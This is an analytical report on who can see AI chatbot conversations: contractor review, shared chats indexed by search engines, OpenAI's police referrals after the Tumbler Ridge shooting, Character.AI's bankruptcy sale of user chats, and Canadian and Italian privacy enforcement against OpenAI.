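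A company could avoid some of this conflict by deleting the text of a flagged chat as soon as a reviewer clears it and keeping only the classifier's score. Investigators would lose some context for later cases, but far fewer harmless conversations would stay in storage for years. Business customers can already hold the data themselves under newer arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI. People with personal accounts can't, and they will assume that deleting a flagged chat worked unless the company tells them a classifier flagged it.

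## Finding out who else can see a conversation

Opting out of training doesn't stop other people from reading a chat. Companies disclose some of these readers in their policies. Outsiders have learned about other readers from contract workers, search engines, a letter to the Canadian government and bankruptcy court files.

### Human reviewers

Google and OpenAI both disclose that people read some chats to improve the models and check for abuse. But neither company explains in its policies how likely a person is to read a user's chats, or whether that person could work out who wrote them.

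In 2025 Business Insider interviewed four contract workers who had reviewed Meta chatbot conversations, which Meta also uses to choose ads. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had hired them through Outlier and Alignerr, two platforms that supply people to help train AI. The workers said they repeatedly saw chats containing users' names, phone numbers and email addresses, and two said they had seen selfies, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies*. They also said unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar work for other Silicon Valley companies.

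Meta told Business Insider that it limits the personal information contractors see and instructs them on how to handle any they come across. That is compatible with what the workers described, because a company can hide the account name and still show a reviewer the phone number that the user typed into the chat.

Four witnesses are enough to establish that some reviewers saw identifying details, since it's hard to be mistaken about having seen a selfie, but too few to show how often this happens. Meta said its chatbot had a billion monthly users at the time, and the four may have received an unusual mix of chats. Their comparison with other companies is even weaker evidence, because it depends on what they remember of different projects. A random sample of review tasks would be much better evidence, but only Meta and its contractors could supply one.

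In 2026 IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI had hired contractors to review ChatGPT chats, which its policy allows. OpenAI provided the firmest evidence of human review that year when it confirmed, after a mass shooting in Canada, that people had reviewed the attacker's account months earlier.

### Shared chats in search results

Many chatbots let users share a conversation by creating a link. The company puts a copy of the chat on a web page, which anyone with the address can usually open without logging in. Search engines find pages using crawlers, which are programs that follow links. A crawler can reach a shared chat once somebody posts the link on a public site, or if the company includes it in a list of pages for search engines. The company can ask search engines not to list the page by adding an instruction to it. Without that instruction, the chat may appear when a stranger searches for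 something in it.

In 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT users make shared chats searchable. Someone sharing a chat saw a checkbox to "make this chat discoverable" and, below it, a less noticeable line that read "Allows it to be shown in web searches". The Keyword's *OpenAI removes an option that lets ChatGPT chats appear in Google search* records this wording and cites Fast Company's finding that about 4,500 shared chats had already appeared in Google's results. Some were about mental health or relationships.

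OpenAI soon withdrew the option. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, said it gave people too many chances to share things by accident, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills "short-lived experiment" where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025). OpenAI also began working with search engines to remove the pages they had already listed.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have broken a commitment, because users had to choose to share a chat and then tick the box, and the text beneath the box was accurate. But someone sending a chat to a friend could easily have thought "discoverable" meant the friend could open it, as Stuckey more or less conceded in his explanation. The pages didn't show who had written each chat, but OpenAI apparently hadn't filtered out identifying details users had typed, CPO Magazine reported.

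Other companies had similar problems. The Stanford researchers had found that search engines could index shared chats from Amazon's Nova. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reviewed transcripts from xAI's chatbot, Grok, that had appeared in Google's results. One contained instructions for making an illegal drug, and another a detailed plan for assassinating Elon Musk, who runs xAI. The transcripts prove that the pages were public, but they don't show whether users had expected that. Anyone judging xAI's conduct would also need a screenshot of what users saw when they pressed the share button.

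#### How to check

Anyone can look for exposed chats. The researchers who found the ChatGPT pages searched Google for the part of the web address common to all shared chats, and got long lists of conversations. To repeat this with another chatbot, a tester can share a harmless made-up chat and note the part of its address before the unique code. Typing "site:" followed by that part into a search engine limits the results to pages whose addresses begin that way. The tester should open one or two results in a private browser window, without logging in, to confirm that they are public, and save dated screenshots.

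Finding chats through a search engine is stronger evidence than a policy or an interview, because a skeptic can repeat the search without trusting anyone. But the evidence disappears quickly, since companies ask search engines to remove the pages once the press notices. An empty result is much less informative, because another search engine may still list the chats or someone may have copied them before they disappeared. Counts of these chats are unreliable too, and CPO Magazine attributes the figure of 4,500 to initial reports.

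Users can check whether one of their shared chats appears in search results by searching for an unusual phrase from it in quotation marks, though this reveals the phrase to the search engine.

### Reports to the police

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada. Later that month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police. The complaint in this case was that OpenAI had kept a user's chats too private.

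OpenAI didn't dispute the main facts. It told a Canadian radio station that it had flagged the account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities" and had considered referring it to the police, according to 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the RCMP, Canada's national police force, confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the shooting.

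At the time of the ban, OpenAI referred a user to the police only if it saw "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". That wording comes from *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the law firm Edelson's description of the case. Edelson also cites a Wall Street Journal report that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the user's account and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. If that is right, people who had seen the same chats disagreed, so the case probably wasn't clear-cut.

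Edelson goes too far when it writes that OpenAI "potentially knew about the shooting before it happened". OpenAI knew eight months before the shooting that a user had broken its rules on violence. Nobody can tell whether that user's chats pointed to an attack without reading them.

On February 26, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's old and new practices in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. The table is based mainly on that letter (O'Leary 2026), but the older threshold comes from Edelson.

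| Subject | When OpenAI banned the account, June 2025 | As of February 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When to tell the police | Staff had to see an imminent and credible risk, and looked for signs of planning | There may be a risk of imminent violence even if the user never mentions a target, means or timing |
| Who decides | Reviewers, after an automated system flags the account | Mental health and behavioral experts also help with difficult cases |
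| What happens to an account like this one | OpenAI bans it but doesn't refer it | OpenAI would refer it |
| Contact with Canadian police | No direct contact point | OpenAI promises to set one up |
| Banned users who return | A detection system missed her second account | OpenAI promises to improve the system |

OpenAI found the second account only after the police had released her name, and then shared it with them.

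OpenAI may have loosened its criteria for police referrals before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that the company had brought in experts to help refine them "several months ago", and that it would refer the account if it were "discovered today". She didn't say whether staff had rechecked accounts they had recently banned under the older, stricter threshold. If the new criteria were in force by January, rechecking those accounts might have led OpenAI to contact the police in time. This is partly hindsight, since OpenAI presumably bans many accounts and very few of their owners go on to kill anyone.

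None of this shows that OpenAI broke a commitment. OpenAI says it applied the threshold it had at the time, which it later changed. Outsiders can't verify whether it applied the threshold correctly, because they haven't seen the chats.

The looser criteria will probably also lead OpenAI to report more people who were venting, writing fiction or describing an intrusive thought, and some people may stop telling a chatbot about violent feelings when talking might have helped. O'Leary promised to work on transparency about these reports. A yearly count of referrals, and of accounts that reviewers decided not to refer, would be a good start.

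### Character.AI's bankruptcy sale

Character.AI is not a frontier lab but a companion service where people create characters and chat with them. Its bankruptcy is worth following because it shows what can happen to private chats when an AI company runs out of money.

The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and sought to sell nearly everything it owned, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). At least seven families had sued it over suicides or mental health harms that they blamed on its chatbots. It had about 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on the service.

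Character.AI's privacy policy contained the sentence "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but it also allowed the company to transfer personal information if someone bought the business. Most people who read that sentence would probably not expect their chats to be auctioned, though the transfer clause fairly plainly allows this as part of a sale of the business.

The case that Character.AI broke a commitment therefore depends on older versions of its policy. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office told the court the policy was "ambiguous" and that the company had updated it on July 1, while already looking for a buyer. The office wanted the company to put earlier versions on record, show whether they had disclosed such transfers, and explain how it had told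 users about changes. If the transfer clause first appeared in July, people who confided in the service before then would have a much stronger complaint.

The chatbot had also given users false reassurance. According to the same filing, when users asked whether their conversations would be shared, it answered "Not without your explicit permission". A model generated that reply, so it's weaker evidence of a company promise than a sentence in the privacy policy. But the company built the product and users had little reason to doubt the answer, so a regulator could reasonably treat it as misleading.

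#### The states' objection

In mid-November Character.AI signed a $10 million contract with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company registered only days earlier. The terms, which appear in court filings, required a court order letting users' chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Character.AI's statements to the buyer about user consent and age checks expired when the sale closed, and the buyer made no promises about privacy after that.

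Oregon's attorney general announced on November 18 that he had secured a court-appointed monitor to review the sale of Character.AI users' data (Nguyen, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026). The following Monday, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, filed an objection to the sale. *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The chats would be sold with IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had given users it flagged. Some chats were sexually explicit, and in others people had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with "therapist" characters.

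Only 12 million people worldwide use the service each month, so millions of the US accounts must be dormant. Their owners are probably not following the bankruptcy and may not remember what they typed.

The attorneys general argued that the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, and could pass the chats on to someone else. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, had told Smalley in October that a buyer would be bound by the old policy unless users agreed to changes. Their account is more reliable for this deal because they objected to specific terms in the signed contract, which Character.AI hadn't yet filed when Saubestre spoke.

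The states also complained that the contract didn't name the buyer's owners. Character.AI then disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was backing the bid, and a judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on November 24, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*.

#### The terms announced in December

The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction on December 1 with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a license to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), described what would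 happen to users' data.

| What the states wanted | What Character.AI announced on December 2 |
|---|---|
| Leave out children's chats | Accounts of users under 18, and their data, won't transfer |
| Leave out other sensitive data | No such exclusion; adults' accounts and chat histories move with the platform |
| Set conditions that protect users | The buyer "is committed to" high safety and privacy standards, with no details |
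| Reject Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder | It won the auction |

Leaving out children's accounts is a real concession, but the exclusion depends on knowing which users are children. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in 2025, which gave teenagers a reason to register as adults. The buyer would presumably receive the chats of any who did so undetected.

Character.AI argues that the transfer is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because the new owner will run the service and existing users will keep their characters and chat histories. That is a fair defense of moving active users' accounts, but it's less convincing for dormant accounts, which the company could have left out unless their owners asked to keep them.

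As of December 5, the sale still needed court approval, and some states still objected. The judge was due to consider it on December 7 and 8. The court's order will matter more than the announcement because it can bind the buyer, while the announcement's phrase "committed to" probably can't. Under the November contract, the order couldn't impose duties the buyer hadn't accepted. If that condition remains, users who don't want the new owner to have their chats have reason to delete them before the sale closes, which the company expects around December 31.

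## Canada's investigation of ChatGPT

Four Canadian privacy regulators investigated OpenAI for three years and concluded that it had broken Canadian privacy laws in developing and releasing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. They published their findings on May 6, 2026, in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). A privacy regulator can ask a company directly how it turns chats into training data. Leaks, court filings and network tests have shown who can see some conversations, but very little about how companies train on them.

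The regulators learned things that users can't find out, such as how OpenAI filtered chats before training on them. But OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems, so they had to rely on the company's own account for some of the most important facts.

### How the investigation worked

In April 2023 Canada's federal privacy commissioner began investigating a complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed someone's personal information without consent. A month later the federal office closed that complaint and opened a broader investigation with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, which have their own privacy laws for businesses.

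OpenAI made long written submissions through its lawyers. Investigators interviewed several of its employees in San Francisco, online and at the federal office in Gatineau, Quebec. Between November 2023 and May 2024, they tested ChatGPT in the federal office's laboratory as an ordinary user would. They created accounts, noted which warnings appeared, exported their data and asked the chatbot about real people.

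The regulators then sent OpenAI a preliminary report with findings and recommendations, and OpenAI replied with objections and a description of its newer safeguards. By the time the final report came out, OpenAI had retired both models, GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The regulators considered the new safeguards but didn't test any later model. In the overview, they write that the findings "are still relevant" to OpenAI's other products. In the full report, they write more cautiously that the findings may be relevant if OpenAI develops those products in a similar way.

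OpenAI cited security, confidentiality and operational reasons for refusing access to its systems. The evidence therefore varies a lot in strength:

| Source of the evidence | Examples |
|---|---|
| The regulators' own tests | ChatGPT showed its notice about training only once; some exported files were very hard to read |
| OpenAI's admissions | It had never measured how accurate these models were about people; it was still writing its formal policy on keeping personal data |
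| OpenAI's claims, which the regulators couldn't confirm | Licensed material made up less than 1% of the pre-training data; in an internal test, GPT-4 blocked 100% of private information |

The admissions are more credible than the claims, but the regulators relied on some claims of this kind when they decided that OpenAI had fixed its problems.

The three provincial regulators can issue orders, while the federal one can only make recommendations, according to a footnote in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's copy of the same report. A company can challenge an order in court, as OpenAI did in October when British Columbia's regulator demanded documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

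### OpenAI's arguments on jurisdiction

OpenAI argued that Canadian law did not apply to anything it did before releasing ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, because it had no office or employees in Canada. If the regulators had accepted this, they could not have examined how OpenAI collected the data for the first version of ChatGPT. The regulators replied that OpenAI had used Canadians' personal information to build the product, had kept that information and was still training models on it.

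The company also argued that privacy law doesn't apply to answers people generate for personal use. The regulators replied that this exemption protects individuals, such as someone keeping an address book, not a business that sells subscriptions.

OpenAI's last objection was that the federal and British Columbia privacy offices couldn't both have jurisdiction, because British Columbia's privacy law doesn't apply where the federal one does. But a federal order exempts businesses from the main part of the federal law for what they do inside the province, so the two laws cover different activities of the same company.

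### The seven issues

The table gives the findings for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Quebec's law differs on openness and accuracy, so its regulator made no finding on either.

| Issue | Finding |
|---|---|
| Appropriate purpose | Developing ChatGPT was a legitimate aim, and training on some chats was proportionate, but OpenAI took too much personal information from the web and licensed sources |
| Consent | OpenAI lacked valid consent for web data and for chats, though Quebec accepted the consent of some ChatGPT users |
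| Openness | OpenAI didn't explain clearly enough what its training data contained |
| Accuracy | OpenAI didn't know how accurate ChatGPT was about people and didn't warn users well enough |
| Access, correction and deletion | People couldn't fully use these rights |
| Retention | OpenAI had no finished policy for personal data and no time limit for raw web data |
| Accountability | OpenAI released ChatGPT before it had dealt with known privacy risks |

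### How OpenAI used conversations

User chats were a small part of the training data. OpenAI told the regulators that public websites supplied more than 99% of the pre-training data. It used chats in fine-tuning, a form of post-training, along with example conversations written by its staff and contractors.

OpenAI described the chats it used as a small subset. The regulators didn't publish a number or percentage, or explain how OpenAI chose the chats. ChatGPT had several million monthly users in Canada by January 2024, so even a small subset could include chats from many people.

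OpenAI left out the chats of users who had opted out and separated the rest from the users' accounts. It then ran the remaining chats through another company's filter, which removed certain identifiers. Finally, it told the employees and contractors who reviewed the chats to exclude anything that might contain personal information.

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the filter missed much of what counts as personal information under Canadian law. It didn't remove opinions or personal characteristics, which can reveal someone's health, ethnicity or sexual orientation. The bakery worker's question about a rash contains no name, email address or phone number, so the filter probably wouldn't have removed it. A reviewer might have caught it, but the regulators don't report any test of how often reviewers caught such information.

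OpenAI stored the de-identified chats it used for training for up to three years, and deleting the original conversation probably didn't remove these copies.

#### What users knew

People creating an account saw this notice only once: "Don't share sensitive info. Chats may be reviewed and used to train our models." From April 2024, people could use ChatGPT on the web without an account. Those who did saw the notice only after sending their first message and receiving a reply, when they could already have shared sensitive information such as their symptoms.

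Ways to refuse training arrived slowly:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | Users could ask customer support to exclude their chats |
| February 2023 | OpenAI added an online form |
| April 2023 | OpenAI added a setting, but using it also turned off the user's chat history |
| April 2024 | Users could refuse training and keep their history, or use a temporary chat |
| November 2025 | OpenAI fixed a fault that had hidden the opt-out from people using a phone's browser without logging in |

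OpenAI told the regulators that only a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out of training by October 2023. This is weak evidence that the rest were happy with it. Many didn't know it was happening, and the opt-out setting made users give up their chat history, which the regulators called a "deceptive design pattern". Users could also opt out through an online form without losing their chat history, but they had to find the form.

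#### Whether they consented

Canadian law distinguishes express consent, where a person actively agrees, from implied consent, which a company infers from the circumstances. OpenAI relied on implied consent, arguing that users chose to type their messages, that most had clicked a button after seeing the notice, and that its privacy policy and help pages explained the rest.

The federal, British Columbian and Alberta regulators decided that OpenAI had needed express consent. Conversations could contain sensitive information, and when ChatGPT was new, many users wouldn't have expected a company to train on their chats or let people review them. A single notice wasn't enough to change users' expectations.

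These regulators had also found that training on chats was proportionate, but a company with a good reason to use someone's data may still have to ask that person first.

Quebec's regulator partly disagreed. In the preliminary report, it had considered the notice inadequate for everyone. After OpenAI pointed to an additional notice window that linked to help pages, the regulator accepted that people with an account or the app had given valid consent. It still found that people using the website without an account had learned about training too late.

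It was much stricter about the default setting. Since September 22, 2023, section 9.1 of Quebec's privacy law has required technology products with privacy settings to start at the most private level. OpenAI argued that the rule covers settings for showing information to outsiders, and that training is an internal use. It also argued that users had themselves turned on training by clicking "Continue".

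The regulator replied that the rule covers how a company collects and uses information, as well as who receives it. Accepting the terms only lets people decide whether to use ChatGPT, while the law is supposed to give them a choice about the setting. A model trained on chats could also repeat something from one user's chat to another user. Under this interpretation, Quebec already has the opt-in rule that the Stanford researchers want US lawmakers to adopt.

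#### OpenAI's new filter

OpenAI has since replaced the old filter with its own tool, which masks names, phone numbers and other identifiers in chats and web data. OpenAI trained the tool on a small part of a public set of examples, then tested it on that set. The tool found 98% to 99% of the personal information and wrongly flagged 3% to 6% of other text. OpenAI also tested it on 80,000 artificial chat excerpts and reported that its results matched human labels far more often than the old filter's did.

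These are good results, but they come from OpenAI's own tests, and real conversations are probably messier than artificial ones. At that rate, the tool would miss 10,000 to 20,000 of every million pieces of personal information. It is also meant to protect opinions and characteristics by masking whatever identifies the person, but it could miss ordinary details like the bakery on Mill Street.

The federal regulator accepted that the new tool significantly reduces the risk and reasoned that people now know more about how companies train AI. It therefore decided that OpenAI may rely on implied consent when it trains future models on chats. British Columbia and Alberta made no finding on this point.

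### Data from the web

People whose information OpenAI took from websites had much less say in how it was used than ChatGPT's users did, since many had never heard of the company. OpenAI excluded some sites from its training data, such as those with pirated or adult content, and for GPT-4 it also excluded sites that compile personal details. It didn't exclude social media or websites aimed at children, and the regulators concluded that the data probably included discussion forums.

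They inferred from this that the training data must have included medical details, political opinions and information about children. They couldn't search the data to check, but it's hard to see how trillions of words from such sources could have contained none of these.

OpenAI called the personal information in its data incidental and again relied on implied consent. It argued that it couldn't contact everyone mentioned on the web, that its models brought great benefits, and that people who post publicly already expect search engines to copy their pages. It cited an Alberta court ruling for the last point.

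The regulators answered that a search engine points people to an existing page, while ChatGPT writes something new that may be false. Nobody posting on a forum ten years earlier could have expected that use, and in many cases someone else had posted the information about a person. Website owners also had little chance to object. PPC Land's *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules broken from the start* (2026) points out that OpenAI had already collected most of the data for these models when it launched GPTBot, the web crawler that site owners can block, in August 2023.

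Canadian law's exception for "publicly available" information is narrower than it sounds. In British Columbia, for example, it covers sources such as directories and registries but not social media. In Quebec, OpenAI invoked an exception for journalistic material. The regulator accepted that this might cover articles licensed from news publishers, but it rejected the argument that training ChatGPT as a whole was journalism.

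OpenAI told the regulators that there was no less intrusive way to build such capable models. They replied that its new filter showed there was one, at least "with innovation and forethought". This argument is weaker than their others, because a tool that OpenAI built years later doesn't show that it could have built one in 2022. The regulators could have answered more simply that OpenAI could surely have left many well-known children's websites out of its training data without inventing anything.

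### Accuracy, access, retention and accountability

The accuracy finding is mostly about what OpenAI hadn't measured. Its own tests in nine subjects, such as history and code, found GPT-4 about 70% to 80% accurate and GPT-3.5 about 19 percentage points worse. OpenAI correctly objected that these tests didn't measure accuracy about people, but confirmed that it had no test that did. When the regulators asked for evidence, OpenAI cited an outside study that found a 3% error rate, but the study tested only how well models summarize a document they are given.

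In laboratory testing, ChatGPT generated a false claim that an academic had worked on a particular research project, and repeated it when investigators asked for confirmation. OpenAI later published tests in which a group of its models, without web access, answered questions about people with an average accuracy of 41%. It reported much better results for GPT-5's reasoning model, which had error rates on biographies of 1.0% with web access and 3.7% without. The tests differ, so the figures don't show exactly how much the models improved.

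The regulators found that when users asked for their data, OpenAI gave them files that took technical skill to open and didn't tell them which other companies might have received the data. People had even more trouble finding out what the training data contained about them. OpenAI would hand over information only if it could link it to that person alone, for example through an email address. Someone with a common name would learn only whether the name appeared. OpenAI applied the same limit to correction and deletion requests. When it could verify the link, it usually blocked the information from appearing in answers, because it couldn't remove the information from a trained model.

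OpenAI had set limits on how long it kept some data, but it kept raw web data for as long as it needed to train new models, which could mean indefinitely. Some of the pages in that data had probably since disappeared from the web.

The accountability finding relies partly on what an OpenAI co-founder told a journalist in 2023. He said that factual accuracy had been the company's biggest worry before launch, because "the model likes to fabricate things", but that ChatGPT seemed somewhat better than other models. OpenAI didn't dispute the quotation but argued that the regulators shouldn't rely on it. The regulators were right to use it, because it shows that OpenAI knew about the problem when it released ChatGPT.

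### Breaking the law or breaking a promise

The regulators assessed whether OpenAI had followed the law, so their findings don't necessarily mean that it broke a commitment. For example, OpenAI had told users that it might review their chats and train on them, and it did. The regulators found that this broke the law because OpenAI hadn't obtained the right kind of consent.

The openness finding is similar. OpenAI stated in a help article that it trained its models on publicly available information from the internet. This was true, but readers might not have realized that the information could include an old blog post or a comment on social media. The law required OpenAI to explain more than it had, but the company's practice didn't contradict the article.

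The opt-out missing from phone browsers comes closest to a broken commitment. OpenAI told the regulators that users could opt out of training, but for a time some people using ChatGPT without an account couldn't find the setting. If OpenAI's public help pages promised the setting to everyone during that period, it broke its promise to those people, even though a fault caused the problem. A dated copy of the help page would show whether OpenAI made that promise.

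### Why the regulators reached different outcomes

All four regulators considered the complaint "well-founded", meaning that OpenAI had broken the law. They disagreed about whether OpenAI's changes were enough. "Conditionally resolved" means that a regulator will treat the problem as fixed if the company does what it agreed to do.

| Regulator | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Federal | Conditionally resolved |
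| British Columbia | Unresolved |
| Alberta | Unresolved |
| Quebec | Conditionally resolved on purpose, individual rights and accountability; unresolved on consent and retention |

The disagreement comes mainly from the wording of the laws. The federal law allows implied consent, and the federal regulator interpreted this flexibly. It decided that OpenAI could also rely on implied consent for future web data, because of the new filter and because the public was more familiar with AI.

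British Columbia and Alberta have stricter conditions. Without express consent, a company generally needs to show either that people voluntarily gave it the information for that purpose, or that it notified them and gave them a chance to refuse. OpenAI met neither condition for the people whose information it took from websites. A better filter doesn't change that, so the two regulators concluded that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain" consent for this data.

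Quebec's regulator wanted OpenAI to check how websites had informed people before it collected their data. It also objected to the default training setting and to OpenAI's plan to keep old datasets as a scientific record without clearly telling users. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* lists only consent as unresolved in Quebec, but the full report also lists retention.

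Under the federal regulator's approach, a company can break the law with an unfamiliar practice and later benefit because the practice has become familiar. The regulator would presumably answer that familiarity counted only alongside better filtering and clearer notices. Under British Columbia and Alberta's approach, it seems that almost no model trained on large amounts of scraped personal information could comply. Yet neither province's regulator ordered OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT, and both declined to decide whether its newer models comply. None of the four Canadian regulators fined the company, although Italy's had in 2024.

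### What OpenAI agreed to change

OpenAI maintained that it had complied with the laws in most respects, but it agreed to further changes:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| May 6, 2026 | Publish and promote a blog post for Canadians about training on chats, the sources of training data and ChatGPT's accuracy |
| August 6, 2026 | Explain the sources of training data more fully in its help article |
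| August 6, 2026 | Show people without an account the training notice before they type their first message on the web |
| November 6, 2026 | Make exported data easier to read and explain how users can challenge it |
| November 6, 2026 | Confirm to the regulators that it has strong controls to keep retired datasets out of model development |
| November 6, 2026 | Test a safeguard that stops ChatGPT from giving the names or birth dates of public figures' children and other young relatives |

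These commitments are much milder than the regulators' original recommendations. The regulators had wanted OpenAI to stop collecting training data from sources with a lot of personal information, including social media and forums. They had also recommended a permanent, prominent warning about sharing sensitive information, and source links for personal information in ChatGPT's answers. Quebec's regulator separately recommended turning training off by default. OpenAI committed to none of these, although the federal regulator accepted that its measures met the "intent" of the joint recommendations.

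OpenAI has to send the regulators a report with evidence every three months until it has met all the commitments. OpenAI published the blog post in May, according to paNOW, a Canadian news site. The other deadlines had passed by December 5, but the regulators don't seem to have announced whether OpenAI met them.

Anyone in Canada can check some of OpenAI's commitments without waiting for the regulators. They can open ChatGPT in a private browser window without logging in and see whether the training notice appears before they type anything. They can also export their data and see whether it is readable. However, only OpenAI can see how it uses the retired datasets. Unless the regulators get the access they were refused the first time, they will have to judge the controls on those datasets from the evidence OpenAI chooses to send.

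## Privacy enforcement in Europe and the United States

Canada's regulators investigated OpenAI and published their findings. Cases in Europe and the United States have mostly ended differently. A court annulled Italy's fine on OpenAI, Irish officials negotiated promises in private, and the most relevant American case concerns a dating site. These cases prove quite different things, although headlines tend to describe them all as "action" over privacy.

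| Official action | What it proves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Somebody has made an accusation | The US case against OkCupid |
| Subpoena | Officials want documents or answers and are using legal force to get them | Several US states' demand to OpenAI |
| Negotiated promise | The company agreed to do or stop something, whether or not it had broken the law | Irish agreements on private messages |
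| Finding | A regulator looked into the matter and concluded that the company broke the law | Italy's 2024 decision on OpenAI |
| Court judgment | Whatever the judge decided, which may be much less than the whole dispute | The annulment of that decision |

In Europe, a "complaint" is usually a request from a member of the public for a regulator to investigate. In the United States, the word also means the document that opens a lawsuit. An agency has normally investigated before it sues, so its complaint deserves more weight than one from a member of the public, but it still gives only the agency's side.

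A court can annul a privacy fine without finding that the company obeyed the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes two European courts that annulled large fines within days of each other in March 2026. A Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon because the regulator hadn't properly assessed fault and proportionality, though the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law. The Court of Rome annulled OpenAI's fine without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

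### Italy's fine on OpenAI

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began investigating because of press reports about the fault, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On March 30, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT briefly became unavailable there. In April it suspended the ban and ordered OpenAI to take several steps, including running an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15.

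The Garante kept investigating, and on November 2, 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million. The judgment in the later court case, Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), lists its allegations. The Garante accused OpenAI of:

- failing to notify it of the March 2023 breach
- failing to prove that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it started using personal data
- explaining its practices inadequately in its privacy policy
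- having no system to check users' ages
- not carrying out the information campaign ordered in April 2023

The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. Four of the five allegations concern duties under the GDPR, and the fifth concerns an order. None is about OpenAI breaking a published promise.

OpenAI asked the Court of Rome to annul the decision, on ten grounds. Filing the case automatically suspended the order to run a campaign. On March 21, 2025, the court also suspended the fine, provided that OpenAI supplied a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the whole €15 million within 60 days, which protected Italy if OpenAI lost. The suspension meant only that OpenAI didn't have to pay before the court had heard the arguments, so it doesn't indicate which side was right.

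#### Which country is in charge

The case depended on a GDPR rule known as the one-stop-shop. If Fernway, the invented chatbot company, has users all over Europe but no office there, each country's regulator can investigate how it treats people in that country. If Fernway then opens its main European office in Dublin, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) becomes the lead authority and handles cross-border cases. The other regulators can object to the DPC's draft decisions, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, settles disagreements. According to PPC Land (2026), eleven regulators objected to the DPC's draft decision on WhatsApp, and the Board made the DPC raise the fine, which was €225 million in the end.

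OpenAI had no European office when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It set up an Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, four days after the fault, and the DPC formally recognized it as OpenAI's European base on February 15, 2024. The Garante had notified OpenAI of its accusations three weeks before that recognition and issued the fine nearly nine months after it.

The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended by February 15. It had sent Ireland its files on those it considered ongoing. The court disagreed, relying mostly on the Board's 2019 opinion. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first regulator has already made a final decision. The Board had written that the problem arises "mainly" with continuing infringements. The Garante read this as limiting the rule to those infringements, but the court pointed out that "mainly"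 doesn't exclude infringements that have ended.

The court also objected on practical grounds that, to decide whether an infringement had ended, a judge would have to work through the merits just to find out whether the regulator had been allowed to bring the case. It noted that other countries' regulators had passed their own OpenAI files to Ireland. It found that no exception to the rule applied, including those for urgent measures and for cases that affect people in only one country.

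The court therefore annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026. OpenAI had won on its first ground, so the court didn't consider the other nine, which included OpenAI's answers to the five allegations. The judgment therefore doesn't show that OpenAI followed the law. Critics can still fairly cite the Garante's conclusions if they mention that the court annulled the decision without testing them. Two months after the judgment, Canada's regulators reached a conclusion about consent similar to the Garante's, though they applied different laws.

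#### What happens to the allegations

The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects Ireland to take up the case, writing in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the case file "merely changes hands".

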